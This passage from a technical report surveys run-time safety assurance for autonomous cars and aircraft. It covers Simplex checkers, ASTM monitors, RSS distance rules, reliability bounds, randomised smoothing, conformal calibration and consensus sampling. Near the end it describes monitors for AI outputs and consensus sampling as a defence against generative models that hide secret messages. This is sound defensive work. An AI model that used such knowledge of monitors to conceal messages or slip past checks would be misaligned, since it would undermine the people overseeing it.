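The strongest case for selection is a verified checker, which works because checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. Engineers cannot prove that a planner with billions of parameters will always leave enough room to stop, but they can verify a short program that calculates whether one trajectory leaves enough room.

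### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers call this arrangement the *Simplex architecture*. A complex controller normally operates the machine, a simple verified controller is the fallback, and a verified checker chooses between them, often many times a second. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, and note that Lui Sha used the idea for aerospace in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation on it under Sha, describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

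The checker has to intervene while the fallback can still work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives a procedure for this. Engineers first define the machine's acceptable states and choose a fallback. They then find a *safe set*, a group of acceptable states that the machine never leaves while the fallback is in control. At each step, the checker predicts the state that the complex controller's command would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the machine carries out the command. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, because both accepted commands and the fallback keep it inside.

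The paper's example is an object moving towards a boundary, with constant braking as the fallback. The safe set contains every state in which the distance to the boundary is at least the stopping distance. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 18.75 metres to stop. It is 20.5 metres from a parked van, and the checker examines a new command every tenth of a second. A command to hold speed would leave 19 metres, so the checker accepts it. A second such command would leave 17.5 metres, so the checker rejects it, and the car brakes and stops 25 centimetres from the van. A checker that tested only for a collision in the next step would have accepted both commands and about a dozen more, by which time braking could no longer prevent the crash.

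Yang, Islam and colleagues call the states from which the fallback can guarantee safety the *recoverable region*. Engineers can often prove safety for only part of this region, and the checker has to reject commands that lead outside that part, even if the fallback could have kept the system safe. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer reduce these unnecessary rejections by switching among several verified fallbacks and computing the safe region for the current context during operation. Their design stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback, which could then also be a neural network.

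### Run-time assurance in aircraft

The standards organisation ASTM has turned this idea into guidance, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) covers any "complex function" that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, including machine learning. Four assured components surround it:

- An input manager tests incoming data, for instance by rejecting a compass heading above 360 degrees or comparing measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves.
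- A safety monitor decides whether the complex function may stay in control.
- One or more recovery functions provide the fallback.
- A switch passes on the output of whichever function the monitor has chosen.

The designer sets an inner and an outer limit. The monitor switches to a recovery function when the aircraft crosses the inner limit, called the trigger threshold. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, the whole system has failed, even if the monitor raised the alarm correctly. After crossing the trigger threshold, the aircraft may recover and return control to the complex function, or continue safely under the recovery function.

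ASTM's example is a ground-collision avoidance system, and the US Air Force's F-16s use a version of it. Here the complex function is the pilot, who may become disoriented or lose consciousness. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over and pulls up, then returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain. Suppose the aircraft is descending at 50 metres per second and needs 150 metres of height to pull up. If detecting the danger and switching take half a second, the aircraft loses another 25 metres, so the threshold must be at least 175 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in measured altitude. ASTM requires designers to account for every such delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

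The guarantee applies only where a monitor can detect the misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If the monitor works at every altitude but the recovery manoeuvre needs an altitude of at least 150 metres, the aircraft has no protection below that height. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the designer must then develop another monitor or recovery function for those conditions, or exclude them from operation.

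Nagarajan and colleagues also explain that the surrounding components need the assurance level that the complex function's task would require. If the complex function's failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery functions all need the highest level. Developers still have to do the assurance work, but on components simple enough for existing methods. ASTM intends this to let them upgrade the complex function with little change to the certification. A developer could retrain a planner, or draw 64 candidates instead of 16, without re-proving the checker.

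### What more candidates add

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives the planner a second attempt before the fallback takes over. If the checker rejects the first action, it sends the planner the constraint that the action violated, such as the position of an obstacle the planner missed. The planner then proposes another action, and the car uses its fallback only if the checker rejects that one too.

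Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action always satisfies the safety constraints, under three assumptions. The checker must be *sound*, meaning it never accepts an action that violates the constraints. The car must start in a state where a safe fallback exists, and the fallback must always lead to another such state. The car must also stay within the conditions for which engineers verified the checker. The proof is short because the car can only carry out an action that a sound checker has accepted or a fallback that is safe by assumption.

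The same proof would work with 16 candidates or 1,000, and it does not depend on how often the planner is right. Under the proof's assumptions, the system is already safe with one candidate, so drawing more cannot make it safer. Extra candidates improve *availability*, the share of the time that the system can do its job without using the fallback. If the checker accepts each candidate with probability s, and its decisions are independent, the probability that it rejects all N candidates is (1 − s)ᴺ.

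This probability falls quickly only if the planner can produce an acceptable candidate in every scene. The table compares two planners whose candidates pass a sound checker 94.05% of the time on average. The first planner's candidates are equally likely to pass in every scene. The second's have a 95% chance of passing in 99% of scenes and no chance in the remaining 1%.

| Candidates | Fallback used, same chance in every scene | Fallback used, no chance in 1% of scenes |
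|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.95% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 0.001% | 1.00% |
| 16 | practically never | 1.00% |

For the planner with hopeless scenes, nearly all of the benefit comes from the second candidate. Drawing more would not help in those scenes, but telling the planner which constraint it violated might. Bansal and colleagues tested this in the nuPlan simulator, with an obstacle in the car's lane that the planner had missed. The car completed 29 of 39 routes. In the CARLA simulator, every such run ended in an emergency stop, but the planner there could not accept constraints. Because the simulators and planners both differed, the comparison does not show how much of the success came from replanning.

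### A checker that is probably perfect

Nobody can be certain that a checker is sound. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to include that doubt in a calculation. The idea arose from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. It has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

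Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. If B is perfect, the combination never fails. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. This gives

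P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

The multiplication is valid here because imperfection is a fixed property of B and does not depend on the input. If p_A and p_B are known, discovering that B has a flaw somewhere gives no information about whether A will fail in the next scene. Multiplying the failure rates of two fallible programs would not be valid, because hard inputs tend to defeat both. Littlewood and Miller needed a covariance term for that case, but it is unnecessary here.

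Assessors can only estimate p_A and p_B, and the two estimates may be linked. If A fails during testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, assessors may suspect that B contains the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C, the probability of a fault common to both, such as a wrong requirement or a broken shared sensor. The bound becomes approximately C + p_A × p_B.

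| A fails on a demand | B is imperfect | Common fault (C) | Bound on both failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 9 million |

The first row uses values that Littlewood and Rushby consider plausible and conservative. In the second, the product falls to one in 100 million, but the common fault keeps the bound near one in 100,000. British assessors commonly reject any claim below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, because some doubt about requirements always remains. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that C might be as low as one in 10 million, as in the last row, but they prefer the larger value because it also has to allow for any links between the assessors' estimates.

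*Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, returns to this problem of linked beliefs for "quasi-perfect" systems. Littlewood and Rushby cite another approach, which is to multiply the claimed probabilities and add the doubts about them. If assessors are 95% confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's chance of imperfection is also below one in 10,000, they can be 85% confident that the two fail together less than once in 100 million demands.

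The bound also averages over assessors' uncertainty about whether the checker has a flaw, which every car in the fleet would share. In the table's first row, leaving common faults aside, the average of one failure in 100,000 demands combines a 99% chance that the whole fleet has complete protection with a 1% chance that every car has the flaw. If the flaw exists, it could let through every failure of the planner, or one in 1,000 demands, which is 100 times the average.

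For an aircraft system under continuous monitoring, the calculation uses failures per hour. Suppose the main system causes a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours, its monitor has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect, and their shared sensors cause a dangerous failure once in 10 million hours. The combined upper bound is one dangerous failure in 5 million hours, and the sensors account for half of that rate.

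A learned scorer cannot serve as B, because nobody could credibly claim that it never makes a mistake. It can only help reduce A's failure rate, and the developer would have to show that reduction by testing. Drawing candidates until the checker accepts one does not improve the bound either. Suppose again that a planner is right 99% of the time and the checker accepts 95% of correct candidates. If the checker also accepts every wrong candidate, the car follows a wrong one 1% of the time with a single draw and about 1.05% of the time with repeated draws.

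### Checking every input in advance

For some aircraft systems, engineers can test the generator on every input in a finite table before the first flight. ACAS X, a new family of collision-avoidance systems, chooses advisories such as "climb" from tables of hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced table for horizontal manoeuvres needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes. A neural network can reproduce such a table in much less space, but with some errors.

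In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center correct the errors with a second, smaller table. They trained networks on the complete tables of two simplified, open-source systems, ran the networks on every entry, and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. In operation, a *Safety Net* looks in this small table first and uses the network's answer only if the input is not there. Testing a network on its training data is normally a mistake, but it is acceptable here because the aim is to copy a known table and no unseen data exists.

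| | Horizontal system (HCAS) | Vertical system (VCAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share reproduced by the networks | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Entries needing correction (calculated from the rows above) | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Total size of networks and corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The small table is a selector with a false-accept rate of zero on these entries, because it lists every error the networks make there. Less accurate networks would need a longer table, but the combined system would issue the same advisories. Greater accuracy therefore saves memory without changing safety, much as extra candidates improve availability when the checker is sound.

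The guarantee of 100% agreement applies only to the points on the table's grid. Measured states can fall between those points, so the Safety Net rounds each state to the nearest one. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, or one every nine degrees if they are evenly spaced. Rounding could then change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees, which would move the assumed position of an aircraft 50,000 feet away sideways by almost 4,000 feet. The original systems instead interpolate between neighbouring entries, so the Safety Net can give a different advisory from theirs between grid points.

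Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net whose guarantee covered continuous regions. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verification software to check each box for points where the network might disagree with the table. If the software could not rule out a disagreement, they stored the table's answer for the whole box. This guarantee is stronger, but it covers only fixed aircraft speeds and encounters with no time left before the closest approach. Christensen and colleagues leave it to future work to extend their own method to continuous regions.

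Agreement with the table also does not guarantee safety in flight. The table comes from a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft, and a Safety Net reproduces any mistake in that model. If the other aircraft reports a wrong position, the system returns the table's advisory for that position, which may be wrong for the actual encounter. HCAS also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), whereas the standards for the real system cover speeds up to 600 knots. Other researchers have addressed safety in flight more directly by proving that the simplified systems avoid collisions in a model where each advisory changes the aircraft's later position.

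Engineers cannot apply this method to a planner that uses camera images. Even an image with 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions. A driving system therefore needs a checker that applies a general rule to each trajectory as the planner produces it.

### Checkers that inherit perception errors

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced the best-known rules of this kind for cars, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Mobileye uses in the design described earlier. A car cannot prevent every accident, because another driver can always hit it, so RSS defines the duties that road users owe each other. *Certified Control* (2021) summarises the guarantee as no accidents if everyone meets those duties.

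One duty is to keep a minimum following distance. RSS assumes that the car in front may suddenly brake as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates during its reaction time and then brakes more gently. The minimum distance, if positive, is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

where v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it can guarantee, and B is the hardest braking of the car in front. With both cars at 25 metres per second, a half-second reaction time, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking rates of 5 and 8, the rear car must stay about 41 metres behind.

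A verified program can calculate this distance for each trajectory, but it needs the other car's position and speed. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) therefore limits the guarantee to cars whose perception makes no errors. If the perception software misses a cyclist, a correctly programmed RSS checker will accept a trajectory through the cyclist's position. Aurora's rule about the roadway fails in the same way if the truck's estimate of where the roadway ends is wrong.

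Such a checker can still be worthwhile, because planning errors can be very dangerous even when perception works. In the mathematical model of driving through intersections in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), planning failure rates of one in a million to one in 100,000 led to significantly more accidents than perception failure rates of one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The planning rate covers the planner and its safety monitor together, so it represents the errors left after checking.

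The original RSS paper addresses perception errors with three sensing subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. It assumes that any two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would. If each misses a danger with a probability of one in 100,000 per hour, the chance that at least two miss it is no more than 3c in 10 billion. That meets the paper's target of one in a billion per hour if c is about 3 or less. In Knight and Leveson's missile experiment, the corresponding average ratio was about 36, which would make the upper bound about 11 times the target. The ratio may be much lower for different physical sensors than for programs written from one specification, but the developer would have to show that.

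Another reply is to make the checker allow for uncertainty. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes an extension of RSS in which an action must be safe in every plausible version of the surroundings. If an object could be 20 or 30 metres away, the checker may accept only trajectories that are safe in both cases. This handles an uncertain position well, but it gives no protection when the true situation is not among the versions considered, for example when there is a cyclist who appears in none of them.

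*Certified Control* proposes a design in which the safety argument does not depend on the main perception system being right. A safety monitor could instead require that system to supply evidence for its conclusion, such as the region of an image that supports it. Checking this evidence is harder than checking a stopping distance, partly because, as *Certified Control* acknowledges, it is unclear which perception properties engineers should try to verify.

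### A checker with its own obstacle detector

Bansal and colleagues use a checker that detects obstacles independently. It groups lidar measurements geometrically, without a neural network, and guarantees detection of any obstacle at least kx + b tall, where x is the distance to the obstacle and k and b depend on the sensor and the method. If, for example, k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres, the checker guarantees detection of an obstacle 0.9 metres tall up to 40 metres away. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared could stop in that distance from about 79 kilometres per hour, or from a somewhat lower speed allowing for reaction time.

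Bansal and colleagues tested the design in the CARLA simulator by recording the planner's actions on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle in the lane, as if the planner had failed to detect it. The car without the lidar checker crashed in all ten runs, and the car with it stopped in time in all ten. Ten runs without a crash can only rule out a crash rate above about 26%, with 95% confidence, so the safety claim depends mainly on the proof.

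The proof assumes that every obstacle is stationary and every sensor works. Bansal and colleagues note that it also covers obstacles moving away from the car, such as traffic ahead on a motorway, but they leave crossing traffic as an open problem. The guarantee therefore does not yet apply to a cyclist who rides out from behind a van, one of the cases where a driving system most needs protection.

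The lidar checker was also very cautious. When the missed obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the car completed only one route in ten, because the checker kept triggering emergency stops. Bansal and colleagues then gave it the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car now braked hard only for obstacles in its own lane and eased off the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes. It completed seven routes in ten without a crash.

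Safety standards normally forbid a checker from using unverified information of this kind. Bansal and colleagues justify the exception by arguing that lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, because neither uses the other's output. They prohibit the checker from using anything the obstacle detector relies on, since one fault could then mislead both. They also argue that safe driving requires correct lane detection, just as it requires working brakes, so the original guarantee did not cover cars that lacked it.

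That preserves the guarantee as they define it, but gives less protection when both functions fail. Suppose a lane error alone causes a dangerous situation 10% of the time, an undetected obstacle does so 90% of the time, and a lane error has a 50% chance of misleading the checker. By their formulas, if both functions fail, the chance of danger is 10% with the original checker, about 50% with the one that uses lane estimates, and 91% with no checker.

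Both functions could easily fail together, because the definition of independence does not rule out a common cause. In the CARLA tests, the lane estimates and obstacle detections came from the same network and sensors. Glare or a fault in the network's early layers could corrupt both, and the error would then also reach the checker through the lane estimate. A developer would need to measure how often both fail together before relying on the exception.

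### Rules that omit a hazard

A checker can be free of programming errors and still apply the wrong rule. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) identifies a flaw in the original RSS distance formula, which compares the positions where two cars come to rest but can miss a collision while they are still braking. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is behind one travelling at 20. Both start braking immediately, the rear car at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at 3. The rear car needs 56 metres to stop and the front car 67, so the formula requires no distance between them. But the rear car gains 10 metres before its speed falls to that of the front car, so it will crash if it starts less than 10 metres behind. A proof that the program calculates the formula correctly would not reveal this flaw, and Koopman and colleagues had to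 extend the formula.

The rule also depends on physical conditions such as tyre grip, slope and the state of the brakes. In the earlier example, if a slippery patch reduces the rear car's braking from 5 to 3 metres per second squared, while the front car can still brake at 8, the required distance grows from 41 to about 86 metres. A checker designed for dry roads would accept a dangerous gap there. Always using worst-case values would require gaps so long that the car might be impractical in ordinary traffic. Koopman and colleagues also note that in some situations no distance guarantees safety.

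They propose dividing the operational design domain into much smaller sets of conditions, such as particular combinations of road surface and slope. Engineers can then prove safety within each set where a proof is possible. The car may still fail to recognise which set it is in, or to adjust in time when conditions change, so the developer still needs evidence about perception. That evidence has to cover less than it would if the car had to understand the whole scene.

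Aircraft have had similar problems. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty. As Littlewood and Rushby recount, two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one the system rated healthier had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but another computer was designed to discard its warning unless both control computers had failed.

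The mistake was in the requirements, so checking each component against its requirements would probably have found nothing wrong. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking a monitor's rules directly from the safety case. For example, a monitor checking that fuel stayed properly distributed among the tanks would have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight.

### When the fallback is the hazard

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers of the A340 probably made it ignore the fuel warning to avoid false alarms. False alarms can also be dangerous. In 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as evidence of a fault in the aircraft's data system. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor, working as its designers had specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument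 displays while they were trying to recover.

A developer therefore needs separate evidence about unnecessary interventions, and that evidence must be stronger when the interventions can do more harm. A false fuel warning only makes the crew investigate, so a modest claim about the monitor may be enough. The claim must be much stronger for a monitor that can blank the instruments or stop a car in a motorway lane. ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful jolts during a switch, and recommends that they set an acceptable false-alarm rate and avoid rapid switching back and forth.

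Extra candidates can also improve safety indirectly, by reducing how often the fallback is needed. Suppose a car stops in its lane once every ten hours because the checker has rejected its only candidate, and each stop has one chance in 10,000 of causing a serious rear-end collision. That is one collision per 100,000 hours. If more candidates reduce the stops to one every 100 hours, the collision rate falls to one per million hours. To claim this improvement, the developer would need evidence of how often the fallback operates and how dangerous it is.

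Extra candidates help only when the checker rejects one trajectory for a reason that another could avoid. If a faulty lidar reading shows a wall across the whole road, a sound checker will reject all sixteen trajectories that continue past it, and the car will stop unnecessarily in traffic.

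## Can sampling produce a guarantee without a trusted checker?

A verified checker needs a rule that engineers can write down, and nobody has a verifiable rule for deciding whether a camera image contains a cyclist. Three methods use sampling to prove properties of a learned component without such a rule. *Randomised smoothing* samples noisy copies of an input, *conformal prediction* uses a sample of past cases, and *consensus sampling* draws candidates from several models. Their theorems rule out quite different failures.

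### Randomised smoothing

A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can alter a neural network's answer, and an attacker can search for such changes. In randomised smoothing, the system runs the network on many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. The standard version comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which tightened the guarantees given by two earlier papers.

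Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the network gives the most common answer to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the smoothed answer stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, the certified radius R is about 1.16.

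The theorem holds for any network because changing the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies, but the old and new distributions overlap. In the worst case, the inputs that get a different answer all lie in the direction of the shift. Even then, a change of size d reduces p only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is smaller than R.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p. The system abstains if that bound is one half or less. If all n copies agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001 to the power 1/n. With 100,000 copies that is 0.99993, which caps the certified radius at about 3.81σ. A million copies would raise the cap to only 4.35σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million.

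Raising the confidence requires far fewer extra samples than enlarging the radius. At 99.9% confidence, the procedure has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of issuing a wrong certificate. Reducing that to one in a billion lowers the cap on the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.53σ, because the developer knows the exact distribution of the noise and can generate as much as necessary. But the certificate covers only whether the answer would change, so if a network misses a cyclist in nearly every noisy copy, the wrong answer "no cyclist" receives a large certified radius.

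Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test images on which the answer is both correct and certified at a given radius. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 64.4% and 52.4% at the same radii for a newer system that removes noise from each copy before classifying it. That system certified nothing at radius 2, because its noise level of 0.5 and 10,000 copies limit the radius to about 1.6. Doubling the noise gave 24% at radius 2 but reduced certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 47.8%. The paper's own method chooses a noise level for each image and reached 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17% at radius 2.

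These radii are small compared with ordinary changes in a car's camera images. Brightening every pixel of a 224-by-224 colour image by 10 levels out of 255 changes the image by about 15, or 30 times a radius of 0.5. The certificate protects against subtle tampering, but a passing cloud can change the image by far more than the certified radius.

Certification is also slow. In 2019, it took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. On another benchmark with much smaller images, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per image, using 10,000 copies of each. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 210 metres in 14 seconds. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that the computation required has limited most tests to 1,000 images or fewer.

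Several methods from 2026 reduce the computation required. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation and is nearly ten times faster. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the result of the sampling in one pass. Its certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of the full procedure's, and the computation saved exceeds that used for training after about 100,000 inputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) cuts the certification step from 1,950 passes to one, although the system still needs 50 passes to choose its answer. This method certified 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. These one-pass methods give a weaker guarantee, which limits only the average rate at which certificates fail over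 many inputs.

Researchers have applied smoothing to predictions of other road users' movements. *TrajRS* (2026) derives a certified radius for pedestrian predictors. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of averaging predictions over 20 noisy copies of the input, but doesn't calculate certificates. In recordings from German roundabouts, an attack that altered a vehicle's past path by up to 25 centimetres raised one predictor's average error from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Smoothing reduced the error to 1.41 metres, and smoothing a predictor also trained with noise reduced it to 0.49. But without an attack, the two smoothed versions had errors of 0.34 and 0.38 metres, about three times the original error.

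### Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction turns any score, however poor, into an accept-or-reject rule with a known error level. Suppose a developer has 99 unsafe trajectories and a scorer that rates the safety of each. The developer accepts a new trajectory only if it scores higher than all 99. If the new trajectory is unsafe and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so its chance of scoring highest and being wrongly accepted is at most 1 in 100.

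The argument requires *exchangeability*, which *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines as a joint probability that stays the same when the examples are reordered. Here, this means that nothing about the 100 trajectories except their order of arrival distinguishes the new one. This condition is weaker than drawing each example independently from the same distribution.

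With 99 examples, the only rule that guarantees an error level below 1% is to reject everything. *Conformal risk control*, which *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced, extends the method from coverage to other average losses, such as the rate at which a system accepts a wrong output. It has the same limit. In the form that Zargarbashi and colleagues use, the developer picks the least strict threshold for which

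(n/(n + 1)) × L + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration examples, L is the error rate on them and α is the error level to be guaranteed. Even if L is zero, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so α cannot be smaller.

| Guaranteed error level | Minimum number of calibration examples |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 |
| 1 in a billion | 999,999,999 |

If each example is a four-second scene, the last row requires about 1.1 million hours of driving. To guarantee a false-accept rate of one in a billion, all billion examples would have to be unsafe, as in the example of the 99 trajectories.

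Even these numbers are optimistic. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, and any particular set can give a worse error rate. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that how much the error rate varies between sets depends only on the error level and the number of examples. With the minimum number of examples in the table's last three rows, the true error rate exceeds the target for about 37% of calibration sets and is more than three times the target for about 5%.

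*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a monitor that examines one planned trajectory at a time. A vision-language model receives a camera image with the trajectory drawn on it, and a small classifier takes the model's internal activations as input. The target was to miss at most 10% of trajectories that would cause a collision within 2.5 seconds. In a simulator, the calibrated monitor flagged 89.6% of these, while the same model without calibration flagged 4.6%. The calibrated monitor also flagged 51.8% of safe trajectories.

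This selector has a false-accept rate of 10.4% and a true-accept rate of 48.2%, so accepting a trajectory multiplies the odds that it is safe by only about 4.6. If those rates held for a planner that is right 99% of the time, about 1 in 460 accepted trajectories would be wrong. The final calibration step used 856 unsafe images, so it could not support a level below 1 in 857. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability may not hold in their experiment. The full set of about 40,000 images came from only 30 scenarios, and images from the same scenario resemble one another.

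Conformal calibration can also cover a whole selection process. In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) used a planner that proposes 15 trajectories and selects one. In each of 150 recorded drives, they compared the selected trajectory's predicted clearance with the clearance it would have had from other road users over four seconds. For an error level of 10%, they took the 136th smallest of the 150 overestimates and subtracted it from every later prediction. A trajectory received a certificate if the result was not negative.

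When they predicted clearance from a single expected future, the correction was 1.43 metres and 68.7% of trajectories in another 150 drives received a certificate. Averaging the worst of several sampled futures instead reduced the correction to 0.03 metres and raised the share with certificates to 87.3%. Between one and three of the 150 trajectories received false certificates, well within the 10% level. Reducing the level to 5% increased the single-future correction to 3.66 metres, and only 40.7% of trajectories received certificates.

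Chang and Ahmed measured errors after selection, so their correction accounts for any tendency to select trajectories whose clearance the system overestimates (the winner's curse). The correction applies only to the exact process they calibrated, so a developer who increased the number of candidates from 15 to 64 would have to calibrate again. The guarantee limits the share of all trajectories that are both certified and unsafe. If 40.7% receive certificates and the level is 5%, up to 12% of the certified ones could be unsafe.

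In aviation, *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to enlarge the box that a neural network draws around a runway. Some of the researchers work at Airbus. A landing system needs the whole runway inside the box to find the runway's corners. At an error level of 30%, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway 74% to 77% of the time. That meets the 70% target, but a landing system would need a far lower error level.

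Changing conditions can break exchangeability. A calibrated monitor will exceed its error level if the car later meets many more of the scenes where the monitor does badly, like the planner in the earlier example that failed more often in rain. Chang and Ahmed found a single-future correction of 0.15 metres when they calibrated on Pittsburgh alone and 2.70 metres for Singapore. Part of that difference may be chance, since each city had only 50 calibration drives.

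The car's movements can also change which scenes it encounters next, so a guarantee for recorded drives does not automatically extend to a car that follows the selected trajectories. Chang and Ahmed claim no guarantee for that case and suggest calibrating on complete simulated drives instead.

Errors also accumulate over time. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the chance of a violation along a trajectory is at most the sum of the error levels at each moment. With a 1% level at each of 40 moments, the guarantee is only that this chance is at most 40%. At ten decisions a second, this method would need about 36 trillion calibration examples to guarantee an error rate of at most one per billion hours. Calibrating on whole hours of driving would avoid the sum but would still take about a billion hours.

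### Consensus sampling

Conformal prediction relies on past cases, whereas consensus sampling compares several models on the present one. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed it for failures that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. The developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm makes up to R attempts:

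1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a candidate from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models assigns to that candidate.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and return the candidate with a probability equal to the result.
4. If no attempt returns a candidate, abstain.

A candidate that only one model would produce is unlikely to be accepted. In an invented example, three planners choose a manoeuvre near the parked van and the cyclist. Planner C is faulty, and the developer has set s to 2.

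| Manoeuvre | Planner A | Planner B | Planner C | Chance of acceptance if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake behind the van | 60% | 50% | 0% | 68% |
| Pass with room to spare | 40% | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| Drive into the cyclist | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A planner chosen at random would hit the cyclist a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returns a plan that hits the cyclist, and with five attempts it abstains about 5% of the time.

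Kalai and colleagues prove that, with R attempts, the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. If models A and B each had a one-in-a-million chance of driving into the cyclist, the chance over five attempts would be at most five in a million, however unsafe model C was. The theorem holds for any definition of "unsafe", so the developer does not need a rule that recognises an unsafe output. It also does not assume that the models' errors are independent.

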